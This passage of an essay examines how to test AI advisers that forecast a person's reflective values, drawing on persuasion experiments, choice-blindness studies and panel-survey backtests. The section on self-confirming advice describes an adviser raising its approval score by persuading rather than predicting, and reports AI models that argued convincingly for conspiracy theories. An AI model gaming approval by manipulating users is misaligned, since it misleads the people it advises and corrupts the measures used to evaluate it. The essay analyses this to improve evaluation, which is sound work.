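She can do any of these without the others. She might answer 8 and wish she didn't, because dinners at her father's house used to be happier. She might be glad that she stopped eating meat but furious to learn that the film that persuaded her was staged. Or she might answer 1 and think that a year of reading and arguing was the right way to settle the question.

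Only her agreement with the view is directly comparable with the forecast. Her approval of the process is some evidence about specification error, because it is her own opinion on whether the year was a good way to improve her judgment. A survey whose only question is "Was the adviser right?" mixes all of these.

### From endorsement to accuracy

The argument that Maya's agreement shows the forecast to be accurate needs four premises:

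1. After a year of reflection, Maya agrees with the forecast.
2. The year improved her position for judging, so her answer is now closer to her ideal answer.
3. Her reflection produced the agreement, and not the forecast itself or some other influence unrelated to good reasons.
4. She would probably have disagreed if the forecast had been wrong about her ideal answer.

Researchers can establish the first premise by asking her. The second is plausible, but new friends, new habits or fatigue over the year could move her away from her ideal answer. Experiments can test much of the third.

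How strongly Maya's agreement supports the forecast depends mostly on the fourth premise. Suppose the forecast has an even chance of being right, and Maya would agree with a right forecast 80% of the time. If she would agree with a wrong one only 10% of the time, her agreement raises the chance that the forecast is right to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. If she would agree with a wrong one 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 57%.

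A thought experiment from the debate about idealized values shows why people might often agree with a wrong forecast. In it, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, who care only about themselves. The novel contains no false statements or obvious errors of logic. An altruist learns that reading it would convert her too, and that she would then be glad she had read it.

The novel may have taught its readers something true about how to live, or it may have manipulated them. They would be equally glad either way, because they now judge the novel by the values it gave them. They give all three kinds of endorsement, since they hold the egoist view, like being egoists and recommend the book. A forecast that the altruist would become an egoist after reading it would be correct, but her later approval would not help settle whether egoism was her ideal answer.

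### How advice produces its own confirmation

An adviser that shows Maya its forecast can have the same effect as the novel. She may treat the forecast as evidence because the adviser interviewed her at such length. She may read what it recommends. She may start cooking lentils and making vegetarian friends because she expects to give up meat, and after a year, giving it up is easier and more appealing.

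A simple model shows how much this flatters the adviser. Let x be the answer Maya would reach without seeing the forecast f, and let w be the weight that the forecast has in her final answer. She then answers (1 − w)x + wf, and the gap between her answer and the forecast is

(1 − w)x + wf − f = (1 − w)(x − f)

If Maya would have reached 3 on her own and the adviser forecasts 8, the true prediction error is 5 points. If she gives the forecast a weight of w = 0.5, she answers 5.5, and the error appears to be 2.5. With w = 1, she gives whatever answer the adviser forecast, so the error appears to be zero. An adviser can therefore improve its score by becoming more persuasive, without learning anything more about her.

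Developers who trained an adviser on users' later approval might reward this. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) show that even a small model can become more persuasive with training. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Its texts on political issues, personalized for each reader, then changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts from the model trained only on the websites.

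But a further round of training, which rewarded the arguments that had changed people's ratings most, added almost nothing. Training on later approval would most resemble that last round, so the danger is real, but such training would not necessarily produce the effect.

### Choice blindness

People can also adopt a view because they believe they already held it. Psychologists study this with choice blindness experiments, in which they secretly replace a person's choice or answer and see whether the person notices. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports one such experiment with 140 people at a Swedish university and a repeat with 232 more.

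Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a tablet. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale, so someone who had agreed now appeared to have disagreed. Half the participants only read out their position, and the other half also explained it. Anyone could correct an answer by pressing a button.

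In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the reversed answers as their own. The table shows how many answers had switched sides from the original when participants rated the statements again.

| | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed and accepted | 73% and 67% | 41% and 47% |
| Reversed but corrected | 10% and 6% | 10% and 8% |
| Not reversed | 11% and 13% | 12% and 17% |

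People chose whether to correct an answer, and they were less confident about the ones they left uncorrected, so the top row partly reflects views that were weak to begin with. Comparing all the reversed answers with those that were not reversed is fairer, because the answers to reverse were chosen at random. On a 100-point scale, reversal moved answers by about 12 or 13 points within minutes, and by about 5 and 7 points after a week.

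Among reversed answers that participants accepted as their own, the immediate change was about 10 points larger when participants had explained the view. They had argued sincerely for answers they never gave, and their arguments seem to have persuaded them. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking corrected more reversals, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

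Attitudes may change without deception. A project summary from the Bial Foundation, a research funder, reports no large differences between choice blindness and a version in which participants knew the view was not their own. It proposes that explaining a view can change someone's attitude by itself.

This means a harmless-looking exercise could spoil the test for Maya. An adviser might say, "After reflection you would oppose factory farming. Can you see why?" She would look for reasons, find some good ones, and perhaps move towards the forecast because she had put them into words. An adviser that misremembered their earlier conversations could distort the test more by telling her that meat had always bothered her.

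### How long AI persuasion lasts

One possible remedy is waiting until the adviser's influence has worn off, but experimental results differ on how long that takes. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory reduced people's belief in it by about 20%. According to Nieman Lab, 2,190 believers took part, and the effect had not diminished two months later. This surprised many researchers, who had assumed that such beliefs meet psychological needs and hardly respond to evidence.

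A follow-up by the same researchers, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), suggests that the effect came mostly from the evidence. In two experiments with 2,193 people, they changed one feature of the conversations at a time. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the AI's replies, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments.

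This is encouraging for the third premise, since it means people can change their minds for reasons even when an AI supplies them. However, people are poor at telling good evidence from bad. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and human persuaders, including champion debaters, argued for policies with members of the British public. Conversations with more checkable claims tended to change people's views more, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Whether people thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to whether the persuader's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

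Hackenburg and colleagues also asked 2,782 of these people for their views again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI tutor's early advantage over a textbook in correcting myths had shrunk after two months, though both still did better than no correction.

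The conspiracy results may have lasted because refuting a specific factual claim for good is easier than permanently changing a policy preference, or they may only appear to have lasted because nobody checked after ten months. Either way, asking Maya a year later is much better than asking her the same evening. But waiting doesn't completely solve the problem, because if the advice changed her cooking and her friends, its effect could grow while her memory of the conversation fades.

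Advice can also change how people judge later claims. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a month after discussing one emerging conspiracy theory with an AI, people scored about 3 points out of 100 lower on general conspiracy beliefs than a control group. The change is small and probably good, but it means that the advice has slightly changed the person who later approves of it.

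### Personalized advisers and future selves

An adviser that knows Maya well and speaks as an older version of her might be especially persuasive. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar adviser built for 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as medical school and law school. Participants spoke for 7 to 10 minutes with an avatar that had their face, aged by 30 years, and a copy of their voice. The avatar described how well one of the choices had turned out.

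Of those who met only the avatar that had chosen option A, 18.4% switched to A, compared with 8.1% of a control group that just thought the decision over. For option B, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. Each group had fewer than 40 people and neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could explain both. But both differences are in the direction one would expect if meeting an avatar made people more likely to switch to its choice.

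A third option, which the system invented from the participant's stated goals, had a clearer effect. For example, it suggested a career as a bioengineering professor to someone deciding between medicine and engineering. After meeting all three future selves, 20% of participants chose the invented option, while 2.7% of the control group chose anything outside their original two. This could help people who had overlooked a good option. It also shows that an adviser can give someone a preference that it later appears to have discovered.

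Repeated contact, as well as personalization, can make people warm to an adviser. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk with an AI about relationships on five consecutive days. For some people the AI used an earlier survey about them, for others it used their past conversations, and for the rest it had neither. Repeated contact did more than personalization to change how competent, useful and close the AI seemed, although personalization affected how people sought advice and shared information. After a year of conversations, Maya might approve of her adviser mainly because she is used to it.

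### Giving some people the opposite advice

The simplest protection is to seal the forecast and let Maya reflect without the adviser. This tests prediction well, but it can't show whether people who use an adviser endorse its advice for good reasons. Testing that requires giving some people the advice and others something else.

Suppose researchers recruit 600 people like Maya and seal a forecast for each. They then randomly assign 200 to an adviser that argues for giving up meat, 200 to one that argues equally well for keeping it, and 200 to no adviser. The sealed forecasts average 5.2. Here are invented results:

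| Group | Rating before | Rating after a year | Say the advice was right for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advised to give up meat | 2.0 | 5.0 | 78% |
| Advised to keep eating it | 2.0 | 1.6 | 74% |
| No adviser | 2.0 | 2.6 | – |

A company that tested only the group in the top row could report that its forecasts were off by 0.2 points on average and that 78% of users endorsed the advice. But the results for people without an adviser show that the forecasts were 2.6 points too high. Of the 3-point rise in the first group, 2.4 points came from the advice.

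The approval rates are even less impressive. Assume that for each person, one of the two pieces of advice is right and the other is wrong. Let R be the share who would approve of the advice that is right for them, and W the share who would approve of the advice that is wrong for them. Because assignment was random, the two groups' approval rates add up to the same total as R and W:

R + W = 0.78 + 0.74 = 1.52

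R can't be more than 1, so W is at least 0.52, meaning that at least 52% of these people would approve of advice that was wrong for them. If the advice had an even chance of being right before anyone was asked, approval raises that chance to at most 1/1.52, or about 66%.

A better adviser might produce final ratings of 4.8, 4.4 and 4.6 in the three groups, with 82% approving of the advice to give up meat and 20% approving of the advice to keep eating it. People would then be reaching similar views whatever advice they heard, and rejecting advice that didn't fit those views. W could be as low as 2%. But the results would be the same if everyone were drawn to a fashionable mistake, and W would then be 82%.

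Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on questions with right answers, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026). Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. With safeguards removed from GPT-4o, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it.

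The participants preferred the AI that misled them, so choosing by user approval would have selected the worse adviser. They rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5), said it gave them more new information, and trusted AI more afterward. They considered the two versions about equally unbiased.

Telling the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but it still refuted them about as well. An honest adviser is therefore safer where the facts favour one side. Honesty helps less with Maya's question, because both sides can make an honest case and the egoist novel contains no false statements.

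The comparison can wrongly cast doubt on a value or wrongly clear an influence. Maya would have loved a different father if she had grown up with one, but that doesn't make her love for this one a mistake. And if no equally powerful novel turns readers into altruists, the egoist novel would pass the test, because readers would take up only the egoist's advice.

### Asking beforehand and looking elsewhere

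Before the year begins, researchers can also ask Maya which ways of changing her mind she would count as learning something, such as a careful reading list, a month on a farm or nightly footage of slaughter. They can ask again afterwards to see whether she still thinks so. The altruist who dreads becoming an egoist would fail this test, because she approves of the change only after reading the novel.

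Requiring approval in advance can also block real insight. Someone who grew up believing that animals feel no pain might refuse beforehand to become a person who worries about them. Asking people to approve the process instead of the result reduces this problem, but then the novel may pass the test, because most people approve in advance of reading well-written books that contain no lies. Approval both before and after is better evidence than approval after alone, but a researcher has to decide how specific the earlier question should be.

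It also helps if Maya's sources of argument are independent. If her reading and her friends' views both trace back to her adviser, their agreement with the adviser counts as one opinion. Researchers could have her choose her own books, or assign people to different libraries and see whether they still reach the same conclusions. They could also present the best opposing case at the end of the year and see whether she keeps her view.

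Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did something similar for ethical reasons. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, they told participants that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This is good evidence that people can recover from bad advice. But they didn't attempt an equivalent reversal with participants whose AI had argued against the theory, so we can't tell whether belief fell because the correction was true or because it came last.

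### Judging which value is wiser

The methods so far ask people about changes in themselves. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, ask people to judge changes in somebody else, which avoids relying on a judge whose own values have already changed. They aim to give AI systems a set of human values to follow, in the form of a "moral graph" that records which values people consider wiser than others, and in which situations.

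They define one value as wiser than another for someone in a given situation if, having learned to choose by it, that person no longer needs the old one there. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it with other things that matter. Maya might start with "keep the family recipes alive" and later decide that what mattered was cooking together, which she could do with lentils.

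The method has four steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request to an AI, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It looks past slogans for what the person would pay attention to in making such a choice, and writes this on a "values card".
2. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from one participant's value to another's.
3. Other participants say whether the person in the story became wiser. If most agree, the graph gains an arrow from the old value to the new one.
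4. An algorithm first developed to rank web pages finds the values to which the arrows lead.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. The resulting graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop of circular judgments. For the abortion request, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, although nobody had labelled these women as experts. Participants then saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair.

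People who disagree about abortion agreed to a striking extent about which changes are improvements. The method could be useful for checking a simulated adviser, by breaking the predicted path from Maya's present view to her ideal one into small steps and asking people who have not taken them whether each is a gain in wisdom.

The stories are the weak point, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The opposite-advice design would help here too. GPT-4 could write an equally good story in which someone moves from the "wiser" value back to the other, and if most people also call that person wiser, they are judging the writing. Accepting a value's position in the graph as fair is also a weaker endorsement than adopting the value above it. The arrows show what most people think,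 so they may be wrong about Maya.

### Regret and its absence

Regret is usually more informative than approval. People like to think they chose well, so they have a reason not to admit a mistake. If Maya gives up meat on the adviser's recommendation and says a year later that she wishes she hadn't, she is drawing on experience of living that way, which neither she nor the adviser had at the start.

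Still, a person can regret different things about a choice. Maya may miss the taste of lamb but think she was right to give it up. She may regret how she told her father, or that she listened to an AI about something so personal, and neither would show that the forecast was wrong. She may also be comparing her actual year, with all its irritations, to an imagined year in which everything else went well. Researchers should therefore ask what she regrets and what she would do if she could choose again.

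The absence of regret is much weaker evidence, because people adapt. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention "immune neglect", psychologists' term for people's failure to predict how well they will cope with setbacks. Someone who copes well with a bad outcome may feel no regret about the choice that led to it. Maya also can't regret missing something she never found out about. Sidgwick's contented man had no regrets, even though he sank into a poor sort of life.

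Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of people who follow bad advice come to regret it, compared with 5% of people who follow good advice. If the advice Maya followed had an even chance of being good, her regret would lower that chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30), or 14%. A lack of regret would raise it only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.70), or 58%.

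## Backtesting against surveys that follow the same people for years

Following Maya for a year takes a year, and checking a forecast of her views at 60 would take decades. For other people, the record already exists. Panel surveys question the same people again and again, some of them for decades. Researchers can use these records for a backtest, which means running a forecasting method on the past and comparing its forecasts with what happened. It could work like this:

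1. Choose a date, such as the end of 2019.
2. Build a simulation of each participant from the answers they had given by then.
3. Have the simulation predict how each person answered a question in 2024 that they had also answered in 2019.
4. Compare the forecasts with the real answers and with the persistence baseline.

The participants never saw the forecasts, so the adviser can't have influenced them. A backtest also covers slow changes that a class or a weekend of discussion is too short to produce. But researchers can't choose what happens to people between the two answers.

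The Dutch LISS panel is well suited to backtesting because its core questionnaires repeatedly ask a random sample of households about the same subjects, including health, family, work, religion, politics and values. The US General Social Survey ran three panels between 2006 and 2014, each questioning the same adults three times over four years. Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer panels from Britain, Australia, the United States, Switzerland and Germany. The World Values Survey is less suitable because it questions new people in each round, so it can show how a country changed but not how any one person did.

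### Predicting later answers

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran the first half of such a test on the LISS panel. From 6,276 members with usable records, they picked 500 for each of two tasks, favouring people who had answered many questions. They built a simulation of each person from answers given before 2023 and had it predict that person's answers from 2023 onwards. One task covered the core questions, and the other covered surveys that LISS ran only once. The table shows how often GPT-5.4's prediction exactly matched the person's answer.

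| What the model knew | Core questions | One-off questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 44.5% |
| 34 background facts, such as age and income | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| Background facts and a profile based on earlier answers | 52.1% | 45.5% |
| All of this and the most relevant earlier answers | 53.1% | 45.2% |

Personal data added about five points on the core questions, and more than half of that gain came from the background facts. Gemini 3 Flash scored slightly higher, at up to 53.6% on core questions and 46.7% on one-off questions. But Jia and colleagues ran the version without personal data only on GPT-5.4, so we can't tell how much of Gemini's score came from the personal data. Accuracy was lowest on questions that divided people and for people who gave unusual answers.

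Despite the 2023 cutoff, this is closer to a test of whether models can predict present preferences than whether they can predict change. To predict a person's answers to the core questions, the models received that person's answers to one-off surveys, and vice versa. They never received an earlier answer to the question they were predicting. The test would therefore treat someone who has been religious since childhood the same as someone who converted in 2022. A test of change needs a person's earlier and later answers to the same question, and the LISS core questionnaires contain many such pairs.

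Jia and colleagues left out some simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common answer, because a researcher planning a survey wouldn't have other people's answers yet. The persistence baseline needs only the person's own earlier answer, so it avoids this problem.

Filling in a gap in someone's answers is also easier than predicting their answer to something new. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mention a language model that Kim and Lee trained further on rounds of the General Social Survey. It predicted people's missing answers well but did less well on questions that were never in the survey, and a question about Maya's ideal answer is always of this second kind.

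### Accurate forecasts with negative skill

Researchers can score these forecasts by their skill, as in the experiments with arguments: 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the persistence baseline's. A model can predict later answers very well and still have negative skill. In this invented example, five people rate their wish to give up meat in 2019 and again in 2024:

| | 2019 | 2024 | Forecast for 2024 |
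|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Her father | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A colleague | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| A friend | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| A vegan neighbour | 10 | 10 | 9 |

The forecasts look excellent. On average they are 0.8 points off, and their correlation with the 2024 answers is 0.98. But the persistence baseline is wrong only about Maya, by one point, so its squared error is 1. The model is one point off for each of the other four, so its squared error is 4, and its skill is

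1 − 4/1 = −3

The model correctly predicted the only real change, but it also predicted four changes that didn't happen. Someone reading the forecasts in 2019 couldn't have told which of the five to believe. Maya has the same problem when an adviser tells her that her rating will rise to 8. She needs to know how often the adviser predicts changes for people whose ratings then stay the same.

### Separating lasting change from noise

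People can give different answers to the same question even when their views haven't changed, because they misread it, round differently or happen to be in a bad mood. Suppose Maya's view stays the same, but her answers vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two of her answers will then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 points. Noise also inflates change in simulations. With some of the methods Bang and colleagues tested, a simulated panel showed about twice the real opinion change.

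With only two answers from each person, researchers can't tell lasting change from noise, but a third answer helps. Suppose a group of people answered 1 in the first round of a survey and 4 in the second. If they changed their minds for good, they should average about 4 in the third round. If their views never moved and the difference was noise, the two answers are equally good guides, so the best forecast for the third round is roughly the average of the two, 2.5.

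Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a statistical test. They call the first pattern "active updating" and the second "settled dispositions". Their equation predicts a person's third answer, y₃, from the first two:

y₃ = α + β[φy₂ + (1 − φ)y₁]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ shows how much the second answer counts relative to the first. If φ is close to 1, the second answer has replaced the first, which suggests lasting change. If φ is 0.5, the two answers are equally informative, which suggests a settled view with noise around it.

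The test can't distinguish a real change of mind that fades before the third round from a misread question. If someone changes their mind for good between every two rounds, their answers also look like noise. A few people who make large, lasting changes can raise φ even if nobody else changes, so the test can detect lasting change but can't show how many people changed. The test also misses a shift that moves everyone by the same amount, because α absorbs it.

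### How little adults change

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions from the three American panels. About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change, and most of the others showed only weak signs of it. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among younger people.

In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) repeated the analysis with a different method that used more of the data. They analysed each question separately in each panel, which gave 536 cases. Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the cases and active updating in 16%, while the rest were unclear. Only three questions showed updating in all three panels: whether people read a newspaper, whether they go to bars and whether they have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because changes in gun ownership should tend to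 last.

Views on gender, civil liberties and whether people can be trusted were among the most settled, with 86 to 91% of cases fitting that pattern. These views are closer than newspaper reading to the values an ideal adviser would need.

Four years is a short time, though, and Lersch found strong evidence in longer panels that people change in lasting ways as they move through life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a lot from year to year.

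None of this shows that Maya's ideal answer is close to her present one. Few people in a panel spend those years studying the ethics of food, so we can learn little from their answers about the effects of such study. Vaisey and Kiley themselves point out that a settled attitude can still change if circumstances do.

People also expect to change little. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 how much they had changed in the past ten years or expected to change in the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change in their personality, values and tastes than people ten years older remembered. The psychologists concluded that people underestimate how much they will change.

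One criticism is that the older people may have exaggerated how much they had changed, since memories of one's former self are unreliable. Another is that someone who expects to change can still sensibly predict no change. If Maya thinks she is equally likely to move up or down 2 points, her best single forecast is her present answer, even though she is certain to move. People looking back know which way they moved, so the comparison favours them. A panel survey avoids both problems, because researchers can ask Maya to forecast her own answer, ask her the same question again years later, and check whether the simulated adviser predicted her answer better than she did.

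### Skill without foresight

Because so much apparent change is noise, a model can beat the persistence baseline without predicting any lasting change. Suppose nobody's view moves and each answer is a settled view plus independent noise with variance s². The error of the persistence baseline includes the noise in both the earlier and the later answer, so its expected squared error is 2s². A forecaster that averages k earlier answers has an expected squared error of only s²(1 + 1/k), which gives it a skill of

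1 − (1 + 1/k)/2 = (1 − 1/k)/2

The skill is 0.25 with two earlier answers and 0.45 with ten. A simulator given everyone's exact settled view would have a skill of 0.5, even though it would predict that nobody ever changes. A language model could estimate people's settled views well from interviews or answers to related questions, so its positive skill might reflect only those estimates.

Researchers should therefore also compare a simulator with the average of each person's earlier answers. When someone's views are really changing, their latest answer predicts better than the average, so the fairest baseline weights the earlier answers in whatever way predicted best in other panels. A simulator that beats this baseline probably captures something about how people change.

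### When the model already knows what happened

Backtests are also vulnerable to leakage, where information about the outcome gets into a forecast that is supposed to predate it. Between 2006 and 2014, many American politicians, including President Obama, came out in favour of gay marriage, and public attitudes moved too. Suppose a current model is given a person's answers from 2010 and has to predict their view of gay rights in 2014. Its training data includes a great deal of text from after 2014, which could raise its forecast and make it look better at predicting change than it is. The LISS study applied its 2023 cutoff to the answers behind each simulation, but the models had probably been trained on later text.

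Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) note in *Time Machine Experiments* that telling a current model to behave as if its knowledge ended earlier doesn't reliably keep later knowledge out of its answers, especially knowledge that is only indirectly related to the question.

However, models seem to have memorized past trends poorly, even though the survey results are public. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, asked four recent models how people in 40 countries would have answered the World Values Survey in particular years between about 1999 and 2023. They mapped the answers on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression.

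The models placed countries fairly close to their latest surveyed positions, but they were much worse at showing how the countries had got there:

- In the ten countries that had moved steadily in one direction, the models typically showed only 45 to 68% of the movement.
- In the four countries that had hardly moved, they showed more movement than the surveys did.
- Six countries had reversed direction, which gave 24 chances for a model to reproduce a reversal. The models managed it 4 times.

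Nearly all the countries moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could do quite well by moving every country that way. Daryani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the periods in which each model's changes took place, which should make the changes fit worse if the model had captured the timing. Only Gemini 3.6 Flash passed this check in every version of the analysis. Qwen3.6-Plus captured the most movement in the steadily moving countries but showed no sign of capturing its timing.

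These results concern national averages, not individuals, but they suggest that a model can describe people's current views well and still be wrong about how those views change, as Li and Ji found with treatment effects. They also mean leakage won't always help a model, because what it learned about a trend may be wrong.

Researchers can remove part of the model's hindsight advantage by adjusting the baseline for the overall trend. If the average rating in a panel rose by 0.6 points, they add 0.6 to everyone's earlier answer before comparing. Information about the overall trend then gives the model no advantage. Information about group differences still could, for example if young people moved more than old people, so the baseline may need a separate correction for each group.

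The cleanest solution is to predict survey answers that nobody has given yet. Researchers could seal forecasts for the next round of LISS, much as Vivalt had models forecast unpublished economics experiments. But checking a forecast of change over ten years would again take ten years.

### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can get results faster by using a model trained only on text written up to a chosen date. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents Polish models of this kind, lists several English ones. ChronoGPT has yearly versions with cutoffs from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT is a series of twelve smaller models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022.

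These dates overlap with the American panels. Researchers could give the 2006 version of ChronoGPT people's answers from 2006, have it predict their answers for 2010, and then give the 2024 version the same task. If the later version did much better, leakage would be a likely reason, although the later version was also trained on more text. But the largest models with yearly cutoffs have only 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), according to *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026). They may be too weak to simulate anyone well, so their failure would show little about stronger models.

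In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to backtest values over centuries. They further trained versions of the language model Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of each period. They then measured each version's values with thousands of questions about moral dilemmas, priorities and worldviews. In the prediction task, an algorithm learns people's preferences one century at a time and scores points for how closely it predicts the values of later centuries.

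The highest score, 31.7, came from a method that adopted each century's preferences as they arrived, which is similar to the persistence baseline. The best method that projected past changes into the future scored 31.3 with the same training technique. With another technique, projecting forward did better (29.5 against 23.3), but both scores were lower than with the first. Qiu and colleagues describe these results as exploratory and far from conclusive.

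Llama 3 was trained on a huge amount of modern text before its extra training, so even the 13th-century version started with modern knowledge. The "right answers" also came from other versions of the model, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that these reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. An algorithm could therefore score well by predicting how a language model's answers vary with the style of its training text.

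Later projects avoided the first problem by training models from scratch on old text. Ranke-4B has versions with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, and Talkie's training data contains only English text from before 1930. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on text from before 1914 and tested it, along with Talkie and others, on events from 1700 to 2025. The most accurate version of TypewriterLM correctly explained and dated only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for Talkie.

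Even these models contain some information from after their cutoff dates. Talkie correctly named the American president of 1936. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 reached TypewriterLM because library catalogues sometimes date a journal by its first issue, which let later issues past the filter. Such leaks were rare, at under 1% of later events even on a lenient count. Leaked social values would do the most damage to a backtest of values, and Luo and colleagues warn that these could also have got in and are much harder to detect than leaked facts.

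Models trained on old text also have no matching panel survey. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library, which mostly record the views of people who could get published. Yakura and colleagues say that talking to such a model doesn't establish what people of the time believed. These models are better for studying how published opinion changed than for checking a forecast about someone like Maya.

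### Change without better judgment

Even a perfect score in a clean backtest would have limited value for Maya, because people change for many reasons that don't improve their judgment.

*How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports on a large study which found that people's values shift in predictable ways over their lives. A simulator could therefore get a positive skill score just by predicting that everyone will take on the values typical of people a few years older. Some of this change is wisdom, but some may come from tiredness, habit or having a mortgage.

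Events also change people's values. Daryani and colleagues mention that several countries of the former Soviet Union moved towards traditional values and a concern with survival after their economies collapsed in the early 1990s. Poverty may have taught people something about the importance of security, or it may have narrowed their attention to immediate needs. A model that predicted the shift would score equally well in either case.

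Fashion is a third reason. Maya might give up meat because her whole office did, then start eating it again when she changes jobs. A simulator could predict both changes accurately and still be far from her ideal answer.

ProgressGym has this problem on a larger scale. Qiu and colleagues call closeness to later centuries a "measure of progress" but avoid assuming in advance which direction is better. Later values then count as better just because they are later. Most people today would agree that the abolition of slavery was an improvement, but they base that judgment on the change itself rather than its date.

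A defender of backtests could reply that researchers could keep only the changes that followed learning. Panels often record when people finish a course, change jobs or have a child, and researchers could add questions about what people have read. If the simulator does well on people who learned something relevant, it has predicted changes that are more like idealization.

The test would be more relevant if researchers selected people who had learned something, whether or not they then changed their minds. Suppose 1,000 people take a course on farming and 100 of them change their minds. If researchers tested only those 100, a simulator that always predicts a change would get a perfect score, even though it would be wrong about the other 900.

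The test would also include few lasting changes, only about 19 if 3% of the 6,276 people in the LISS study took such a course and a tenth of those changed their minds permanently. And people who choose a course on farming may already have been changing their minds, in which case taking the course is partly a result of the change.

Researchers could test predictions only against changes that people themselves describe as improvements. This would exclude some obvious failures, such as a person who started drinking after a divorce and regrets it. But people tend to approve of whoever they have become, so this would still include many changes that seem like improvements only after they have happened.

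A stronger design would combine a panel with an experiment. Researchers would offer a randomly chosen half of the members a course on farming and keep asking everyone the same questions for years. Comparing the halves would show the effect of offering the course, since ageing, events and fashion affect both. Repeated answers would show how much of the effect lasted. A simulator would have to predict who changes, by how much and for how long. But a one-sided course might have effects that last just as long as a fair one's.

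## Circularity: every test assumes a theory of idealization

Each of the tests relies on a view about what would improve Maya's judgment. A briefing makes sense if she lacks facts, and a list of her contradictions makes sense if she needs to be more consistent. Waiting a year for her verdict makes sense if living with a question helps people answer it. All of this is plausible, but researchers have to take it for granted, because the tests can't show that it is true. The full argument has five steps:

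1. A test of a forecast about Maya's ideal answer compares the forecast with what people say after some procedure that researchers can carry out.
2. The comparison is evidence about her ideal answer only if that procedure moves people towards their ideal answers.
3. Whether it does depends on which theory of idealization is correct.
4. What people say after the procedure doesn't show which theory is correct.
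5. So a successful forecast doesn't support the theory behind the procedure over its rivals, and anyone whose theory rejects the procedure has no reason to count the success as evidence about Maya's ideal answer.

The fourth premise is the one to argue about. Let F be the theory that an ideal answer requires full information, and C the theory that it requires coherence with the person's present commitments. Suppose that people like Maya take a long course on farming and end up at 8 on average. F and C are theories about what such an answer is worth. Neither implies anything about which number people will give, so supporters of both should have found the 8 equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

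odds of F over C after the result = odds before × P(result | F) / P(result | C)

If both probabilities are 0.3, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The premise would be false if a theory of idealization also predicted something observable.

### One forecast, two verdicts

Suppose Maya is firmly committed to the views that dinners with her father come first and that people shouldn't cause suffering for trivial reasons. On the information theory, her ideal answer is the one she would give if she knew everything relevant, even if that knowledge changed these commitments. On the coherence theory, it is the answer that best fits her present commitments once she has resolved the conflicts between them.

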